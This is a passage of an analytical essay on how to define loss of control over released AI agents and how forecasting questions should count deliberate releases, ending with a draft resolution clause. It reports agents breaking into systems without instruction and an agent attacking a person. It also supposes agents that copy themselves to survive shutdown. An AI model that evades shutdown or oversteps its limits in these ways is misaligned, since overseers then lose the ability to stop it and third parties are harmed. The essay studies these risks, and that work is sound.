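Tracing can also excuse an operator. The driver is not responsible if somebody tampered with his brakes or secretly drugged his tea. An operator may have a similar excuse if a hacker takes over the agent, or if the model's developer concealed a dangerous flaw in it.

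In some cases nobody is clearly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will use it carefully, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A model's developer and a hobbyist could easily make the same assumptions about each other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that, to prevent this, people who rely on such a system should first check that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. For a released agent, this would include checking whether anyone can stop it.

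### A drawer, a broken key, a death and a change of mind

Suppose an operator sets up an agent to sell second-hand books from one rented server. He can log in to it only with a hardware key. One Friday, the agent starts taking money for books it does not have.

In one version of the story, the operator keeps the key in his desk drawer. He can stop the agent in five minutes if he is at home, but not if he is at sea for a week. He is then like the trained tennis player in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to do it now. The agent's customers need the operator to have the specific ability. He can lose and regain control as he travels, without giving anything up or changing the agent.

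Now suppose he cut the key in half on the day of the launch. He has given up his own control of the agent, but it isn't out of everyone's control, because the hosting company can still turn off the server.

In the third version, the key is intact but the operator has died. He did not choose to give up control, but he no longer has it. Chin and colleagues treat death as the most complete loss of the ability to set goals, and therefore of control. If his sister knows about the key and has the right to use it, control passes to her. If nobody else knows about it, control ended when he died, even though the key, the server and the agent are unchanged.

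Finally, suppose he cut the key in half and is alive to regret it. He differs only in how he feels from an operator who cut his key and is happy about it. If regret were enough to turn relinquishment into loss of control, an agent could go out of control just because its operator's mood changed. The customers are no better off if he is content. He has been without the key since the launch, though he may not discover until Friday that he needs it.

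### Would it stop if someone tried?

In all four versions, the customers' position depends on whether anyone can stop the agent soon enough, not on what the operator originally intended or later felt. A possible test, then, is whether the agent would stop in time if someone entitled to stop it tried to do so now.

An entitled person is someone with a right to stop the agent, such as the operator, the hosting company or a court, but not someone who stole the key. The test assumes that an entitled person tries to stop the agent, so it does not matter whether anyone currently wants to. The word "now" is included because people can gain or lose the ability to stop it. "In time" means before a particular harm, such as the agent spending its customers' money, becomes irreversible.

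Control is lost when the answer changes from yes to no. If the answer was never yes, Lee's remark applies, and there was no control to lose. One can ask the question about a single person or about everyone entitled to act. In the case of the bookseller with the broken key, the answer is no for the operator but probably yes for the hosting company.

The test is a version of an old theory about abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conditional analysis. It holds that someone has an ability to do something if she would do it if she tried. One familiar objection, among many, is that a man in a coma might well raise his arm if he tried, but he cannot try. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that a newer theory, on which an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries, shares some of the older theory's problems.

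Like the man in the coma, the dead bookseller is unable to try, so the test has to be about people who can. Death is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether someone can try if he has grown so attached to his agent that he cannot bring himself to switch it off.

The word "entitled" also causes trouble. Governments can do a great deal in an emergency, and if they count as entitled to destroy a data centre, hardly any agent is out of control. The test therefore needs to limit how much damage or expense the attempt may cause. "In time" needs a limit too. If it means before any harm occurs, nobody controls an agent that can post an insult in a second. That standard would also imply that nobody controls a dog, so it is too strict.

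A more practical problem is that the test ignores whether anyone would notice a problem. The operator who reads her log a day late passes the test all through Monday, because the agent would have stopped if she had tried to stop it. MJ Rathbun's operator also passes, throughout the attack and the six days after it. How well other people are protected also depends on how long it would take somebody to try to stop the agent.

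The biggest weakness of judging control by whether someone could stop an agent is that people rarely try. An operator who wants to see what an agent does next has a reason to leave it running, since stopping it could spoil the experiment. The operator may look at the off switch and conclude that it works, but an agent could be built to copy itself elsewhere as soon as someone begins to shut it down, and the operator wouldn't find this out until they tried.

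Operators could hold drills in which they stop the agent and then restart it. These would give them more evidence that the switch works than never pressing it, but the evidence would still be limited. If ten independent drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that the drills resemble a real emergency, when the operator may be asleep and the agent may be doing something it has never done before.

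## How should forecasting questions count deliberate releases?

Every forecasting question has to resolve YES or NO, and the person resolving it usually has little more than news reports to go on. They can't easily tell whether an agent would have stopped if someone had tried to stop it, because in most cases nobody tried. Question writers have therefore used other tests, such as what the operator intended, how the developer trained the model, or whether the owner of a computer the agent invaded had consented. These tests can give different answers for the same released agent.

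Most of the questions come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users. Manifold users write their own questions and trade shares in the answers, mostly with play money. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens, so a price of 0.82 implies a probability of about 82%. Manifold's markets on these subjects often have fewer than 50 traders, so their prices are only rough estimates.

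### What the existing rules count

Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* has the most direct rule about deliberate release, and Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* reproduces its fine print. "Either an accident or an intentional release" can count, but the copying must not rely on continued human control. If the operator has to send a signal after the release to keep it going, the system doesn't qualify. The system may still send data back to the operator, or spread because a victim clicked a link. For a YES, a system based on a large language model or similar must copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least 10 of them must belong to a different person or company, and at least one copy must go on to copy itself. Manifold's traders put the chance of a YES at 82%.

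This works fairly well for released agents, because it depends on what the operator does after the launch and not on why he launched the agent. But the numbered conditions do not require the owners of the other devices to object, so an experiment on ten friends' computers might qualify, although the phrase "virus-like" suggests that the writer meant unwelcome spread.

Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware* closes that gap. The answer is the year of the first compelling evidence that a virus designed by a malicious actor and containing a neural network has spread across users' hardware, or that an AI has spread to new hardware to get more computing resources or to avoid being turned off. Either kind of spread must be against "user intent", meaning the wishes of whoever uses the new hardware. The wishes of the AI's original user are irrelevant, so a deliberate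 release can count. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which resolved NO, had a similar rule about the will of each computer's owner.

One trader pointed out that a virus might query a language model in the cloud, in which case the virus replicates but the model does not. This problem affects most of today's agents, and an OpenClaw agent that copied itself would probably work this way. However, *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype of a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it compromises. The prototype would not count under the virus question because it was a controlled demonstration, but a deliberate release of something like it would.

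Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* uses the AI's training as a criterion. The question resolves YES if a major AI "not trained to cause harm" causes or attempts significant harm and this becomes public. The examples include an assistant that installs software to turn itself back on and a chatbot that blackmails its users. The market's probability of YES was 89%.

Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* counts deaths only if the AI's actions were "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators". It excludes incidents in which operators knew the risks but ignored them, as well as deaths from human decisions in which the AI was only a tool.

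The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, took more trouble over its wording. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which events would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. One of them ends in YES if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown "power-seeking behavior". The list of such behaviours includes:

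- acquiring a large amount of computing;
- opening or taking control of a bank account or crypto wallet;
- trying to manipulate people into acting on its behalf;
- infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons;
- taking steps to spread, or to get around attempts to curtail it;
- hacking.

The system must do at least one of these things "autonomously". Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is a lightly edited version that also requires credible sources to report the shutdown attempt. Its traders put the chance at 66%.

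The expert behind this question had described conflicts "that cause you to shut down AI system". The final rule requires only that the shutdown come after the behaviour, so the question could resolve YES if a company retired an old model for ordinary reasons and that model had once opened a wallet. The question may already have been answered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face without being instructed to and OpenAI then shut down the test runs. Those models surely cost more than $5 million, but OpenAI kept them, so it is debatable whether ending the runs disabled "an AI system".

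### Scoring the agents

The table applies the five rules to three real agents and to the imaginary horoscope seller. The seller's operator destroyed every key, and hosting companies cannot remove its copies.

| Question | ChaosGPT | Truth Terminal | MJ Rathbun | Horoscope agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication before 2030 | No | No | No | Yes, with enough copies |
| Public "rogue AI" incident | Yes on the wording, no on its stated purpose | Probably not | Arguable | No, it does no serious harm |
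| A million deaths from rogue AI | No | No | No | No |
| Shutdown after power-seeking | No known attempt by OpenAI | No | No | Only if the model's developer tries to disable it |
| AI virus | No | No | No | Arguable, since it rents its servers |

The real agents mostly fail to meet the questions' basic criteria. None of them copied itself or killed anyone, so the rules about intention never apply.

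The power-seeking question mentions a crypto wallet, which doesn't quite fit Truth Terminal because Andy Ayrey held the keys. Manipulation is a better fit, as Ayrey said the bot had persuaded him to act for it. The answer is still no, because he didn't try to shut it down and his own work on the model presumably cost far less than $5 million. The wallet item does fit an Automaton agent, so the question would count a product feature as a warning sign.

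MJ Rathbun's operator disabled the agent after it behaved badly, but this would not count because the rule covers only developers who act against their own systems, and the operator had not developed the underlying models. This keeps hobbyists from triggering the question by shutting down their own agents, though a hobbyist's agent could still count if its model's developer took action against it.

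An older Metaculus question, *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), was about exactly this kind of agent. It opened about five weeks after ChaosGPT's first video and concerned reports that someone had used such a system "to do significant real-world harm". The 43 forecasters gave a median date of 5 May 2024, but the question was still awaiting resolution in November 2025, three months before MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh. The wording "used to do" suggests that misuse counts, but it is unclear how much harm is significant.

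### Trained to harm, or told to harm

The wording of the rogue-AI question and its purpose lead to different answers about ChaosGPT. On 2 April 2023, three days before ChaosGPT's first video, the question's author listed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 among the models that counted as major, so the dispute over which of them ChaosGPT used doesn't matter. OpenAI had not trained either model to cause harm. The author also promised to interpret attempts liberally, so that a model advising people not to install security updates would count. ChaosGPT looked for the most destructive weapons available as a step towards destroying humanity. That was a feeble attempt at harm, but surely a more serious one than bad advice about updates.

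As worded, the question should have resolved YES within days because of ChaosGPT. But its author explained that it was about "spontaneously developing harmful goals", and ChaosGPT's goals came from its operator. The closest excluded example is a graduate student who deliberately trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes, and whose AI then breaks out of a real one. ChaosGPT's operator did something similar with a prompt. Changing "not trained" to "not trained or instructed" would make the wording match the question's purpose.

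The same change would make MJ Rathbun harder to score. As the question stands, it does not matter whether the operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, since nobody trained the model to do it. If instructions mattered, the answer would depend on evidence that the operator has deleted.

Under the foresight rule in the question about a million deaths, fewer disasters can count as rogue AI as people come to understand the danger better. Auto-GPT's documentation warned users about continuous mode, so an operator who read the warning and went ahead knew there was a risk. A company that published a 5% estimate of catastrophe and released its system anyway would be in the same position.

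McCaslin and colleagues used several rules about intention in a single study. One question counts damage as accidental only if "the groups that designed or deployed" the AI did not intend it. Another covers incidents that later analyses cannot attribute "entirely to human error/malice". A third, about 10,000 deaths, has no rule about intention. A fourth, about a million deaths and an inadequate response, requires experts to judge that the people with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions, "if such humans exist," did not intend the deaths.

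That last rule has an odd result when someone gives up control of an agent on purpose. Suppose a terrorist releases an agent to kill a million people. If he keeps an off switch, the deaths arguably don't count, because he intended them and still has nominal control. If he throws the switch away, the same deaths may count, because his intention may no longer matter. Eight skilled forecasters expected the answer to this forecasting question to change their estimates of extinction risk more than the answer to any other.

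Two other Manifold questions are clearer. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* excludes any agent that a person deployed to cause damage. If the instructions were not meant to be harmful, it "doesn't matter how closely the agent was following instructions". *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* allows broad instructions such as "improve our security" but not direct orders to break in. Both rules suit operators like Bottleneck Labs, whose agents were given ordinary goals and produced spam. Neither rule is easy to apply to an operator whose goal is "cause chaos", because that goal is both broad and malicious.

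By contrast, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which requires more than $100 million of damage in 2026, has conflicting rules. An AI that "behaves autonomously in harmful ways" counts, but one that was "operating as designed (even if harmful)" does not. A deliberately released, destructive agent could fit both descriptions. According to a note at the top, an AI wrote the rules.

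### How much the wording is worth

An invented example shows how far a rule about releases can move a probability. Suppose that escapes serious enough to count happen 0.1 times a year on average, or once a decade, and that qualifying releases happen 0.5 times a year. If events occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

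For a question that runs for two years, the rules give these results. The last two rows assume that one agent in five survives a serious attempt to stop it.

| What counts | Events a year | Two-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes only | 0.1 | 18% |
| Releases only | 0.5 | 63% |
| Escapes and releases | 0.6 | 70% |
| Escapes, plus releases that survive an attempt to stop them | 0.2 | 33% |
| Any agent that survives an attempt to stop it | 0.12 | 21% |

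Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen in the next two years could still give 18% and 70% as the probability of loss of control, because one of them assumed that deliberate releases don't count. Anyone who compares forecasts from different questions could mistake this difference for a disagreement about AI.

Combining the two kinds of event also makes a YES less informative about whether models are getting past their developers' limits. If both count, the chance that a YES includes at least one escape is only 18/70, or about 26%.

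The formula is too simple in two ways. Releases are probably not independent, since a famous one may inspire several imitations. Forecasters also don't know the rates. If the release rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 a year, it still averages 0.5, but the probability that at least one event of either kind happens falls from 70% to about 60%.

One escape a decade is also far too low if minor escapes count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the open internet and broke into real infrastructure. That was days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The year before, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had given a median date of July 2028 and only a 25% chance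 that it would happen before the end of January 2027. A rate of 0.1 escapes a year makes sense only for a question with a high threshold, such as a billion dollars of damage.

A high threshold also makes the choice between the rules matter less, because few hobbyists could release anything that destructive. Releases might outnumber escapes by a hundred to one at ChaosGPT's level of harm, but at a billion dollars in damage, escapes from large companies might be more common, at least until capable models are cheap to run. A question writer can therefore avoid some of the difficulty of judging intention by raising the threshold, but the answer will then come only after a disaster.

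### Making a YES happen

These calculations assume that forecasters only predict the number of releases, but a forecaster who can release an agent can also make the question resolve YES. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to prediction markets. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

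In February 2026, people could bet real money on Polymarket on whether an agent from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, would sue a human by the end of the month. According to the rules Struct reproduces, a lawsuit that a human filed explicitly on an agent's behalf would count, even if a court then dismissed it. So anyone willing to pay a filing fee could trigger a YES, whether or not any agent had tried to sue. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* nonetheless treats a price of nearly 45 cents as traders' estimate of the chance of legal action. YES later traded at 99.9 cents, and total trading volume was about $663,000.

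If a question counts deliberate releases, a trader could profit by buying YES shares and releasing an agent herself, because a release costs little. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $400 each to run for three days. If YES shares cost 18 cents, she pays $900 for 5,000 of them and collects $5,000 if the answer is YES, a profit of $4,100 before the cost of the release. If she can always buy that many shares and the release costs $400, the scheme stays profitable until the price reaches 92 cents. Other traders who realise this will bid up the price, which will then depend more on the cost of a stunt than on the behaviour of AI.

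A trader can rig the question more easily toward YES, which takes only one release, than toward NO, which would require preventing everybody's. Play money weakens the motive but does not remove it, since some people would release an agent for the attention, as ChaosGPT's operator probably did. Rigging also depends on the question setting a low bar. An amateur would need only an afternoon to get an agent to insult someone, but probably couldn't make it survive on 50 machines.

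Manipulating this kind of question can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the market. Someone who releases an agent to win a bet may not be able to take it back, whereas a frivolous lawsuit mostly wastes a court's time.

### Excluding releases

The simplest remedy is to count only escapes. A forecasting exercise from Stanford (2025) does roughly this by requiring that an AI's harmful actions "were not the result of deliberate guidance by humans." This keeps the question close to what many people worry about and removes the incentive to release an agent to win a bet.

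It is unclear what counts as "guidance" for a released agent, however. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, which copies its background from a Metaculus question, likewise explains "independently" as "without human guidance". ChaosGPT's operator guided it by setting its goals, but MJ Rathbun's operator boasted of giving hardly any guidance. An agent could therefore pass this test because its operator was careless. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also covers 100 deaths, has a similar result. Its creator considered it "a clear YES" if people had neglected checks they were supposed to make, but was much less sure about an AI that was following orders.

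To exclude releases, a resolver must also prove what the operator intended. MJ Rathbun's operator is anonymous, so a resolver would have to rely on something like Shambaugh's estimate of a 75% chance that nobody ordered the attack. That would meet the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard in the question about damage to major companies, but not a 90% standard. Manifold also lets a resolver settle a market at a percentage, though the creator of the billion-dollar question thought fine gradations would be too subjective.

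It may not even be clear whether an AI acted. Fortune (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, and that the site could not distinguish an AI from "a human with a script."

Even a small error rate matters when releases are more common than escapes. Suppose resolvers classify 90% of releases and 90% of escapes correctly. With the invented rates, they would record 0.14 escapes a year (0.09 real ones and 0.05 mislabelled releases), which raises the two-year probability from 18% to 24%. More than a third of the recorded escapes would really be releases.

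The worst cost is that the question could end in NO while a released agent does enormous damage that nobody can stop.

### Counting releases separately

A second remedy is to count both kinds and report them separately. The format of Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* suits this, because people can add separate options for different incidents, whether caused by a problem with an AI system or by misuse of one. A writer could also ask two questions with the same threshold, one about any incident and the other about escapes only. In the invented example, their probabilities would be 70% and 18%, and the 52-percentage-point difference would be the chance that releases happen but escapes do not.

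Using both a broad and a narrow question gives readers the most information and keeps a serious release from going uncounted. An incident of unknown origin can count toward the broad question but not the narrow one.

If the subject is split into a broad and a narrow question, somebody still has to judge intention to decide what belongs in the narrow one, but a mistake there does less damage. The broad question remains as easy to manipulate as before. Splitting also leaves fewer forecasters on each question, and some of these markets already have fewer than ten traders. News reports may also quote only the higher of the two forecasts.

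### Counting releases only after someone fails to stop them

The third remedy is to count a release only if someone has tried to stop the agent and failed. A resolver can then observe whether the agent stops when someone tries to stop it, without having to find the operator or work out what he intended. A stunt is also much less likely to count, because a typical agent on a laptop or a rented server would stop when somebody closed the program or shut the server down. A trader who did release an agent that survived would be causing the event rather than faking it, which is a good reason not to offer large sums of real money on such a question.

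The drawback of this rule is that an agent counts only if someone has tried to stop it. An agent that nobody has noticed, or that everyone considers harmless, would not count, however hard it might be to stop. Nor would an agent that did all its damage in an hour and then stopped at the first request. The rule would have excluded everything that happened in 2026, so it is useless as an early warning.

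It is also hard to decide whether escapes, like releases, should count only after a failed attempt to shut the agent down. If they count without one, the resolver must again decide whether each incident was an escape or a release. If they require one, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't count, because OpenAI shut the runs down once it decided to.

### A draft clause

For a question about loss of control, requiring a failed attempt in every case is probably the better choice, since it spares the resolver from relying on an anonymous person's account of his own motives. A writer could add the following clause to whatever threshold of harm the question already has:

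> An incident counts whatever the operator intended, even if a person released the AI system on purpose. It counts only if someone took a step that would normally stop such a system, such as ending its process, shutting down its server or cutting off its access to a model, and the system was still acting 72 hours later. A request to the operator is not enough. Copies that the system made of itself count as the same system, but copies that a person started after the attempt to stop it do not. Evidence from at least one party independent of the operator must confirm both the attempt and its failure. The resolver will record the incident as an escape, a release or unknown, but this does not affect the result.

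The third rule keeps an operator from producing a YES by restarting the agent whenever someone shuts it down. The fourth makes it harder to stage a failure, though two conspirators could still stage one. The 72-hour limit is arbitrary. A shorter one would catch faster agents but also count more cases in which a company was merely slow to find the right server.

The question's writer has to settle such details before anyone forecasts. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) describes a lawsuit over whether a company had sold any bitcoin by a certain date, which is much easier to determine than whether an agent was still acting.

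ChaosGPT does not count under the clause. Twitter banned its account, but there is no record of anyone trying and failing to shut down the program. Truth Terminal does not count because nobody tried to stop it. MJ Rathbun does not count, whether or not its operator ordered the attack, because it stopped when the operator shut it down. Shambaugh's public appeal does not change this, because it was only a request.

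The Qwen agent is a closer case because it found another way to reach people after two email providers blocked it. But the providers were protecting their own services, and the agent stopped when Bottleneck Labs halted it.

The horoscope agent counts if it meets the question's harm threshold, because its copies keep running after hosting companies shut down their servers. The resolver would not need to know who released it.

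OpenAI's agents do not count under this clause, so a question that uses it needs a companion question about escapes. The companion could cover any AI system that gets past a limit its operator meant to enforce and breaks into someone else's computers. The answer would still depend on the operator's intention, but the question could be restricted to known operators whose records outsiders have examined, as METR examined OpenAI's. Nobody will be able to examine MJ Rathbun's server in that way because it was deleted.
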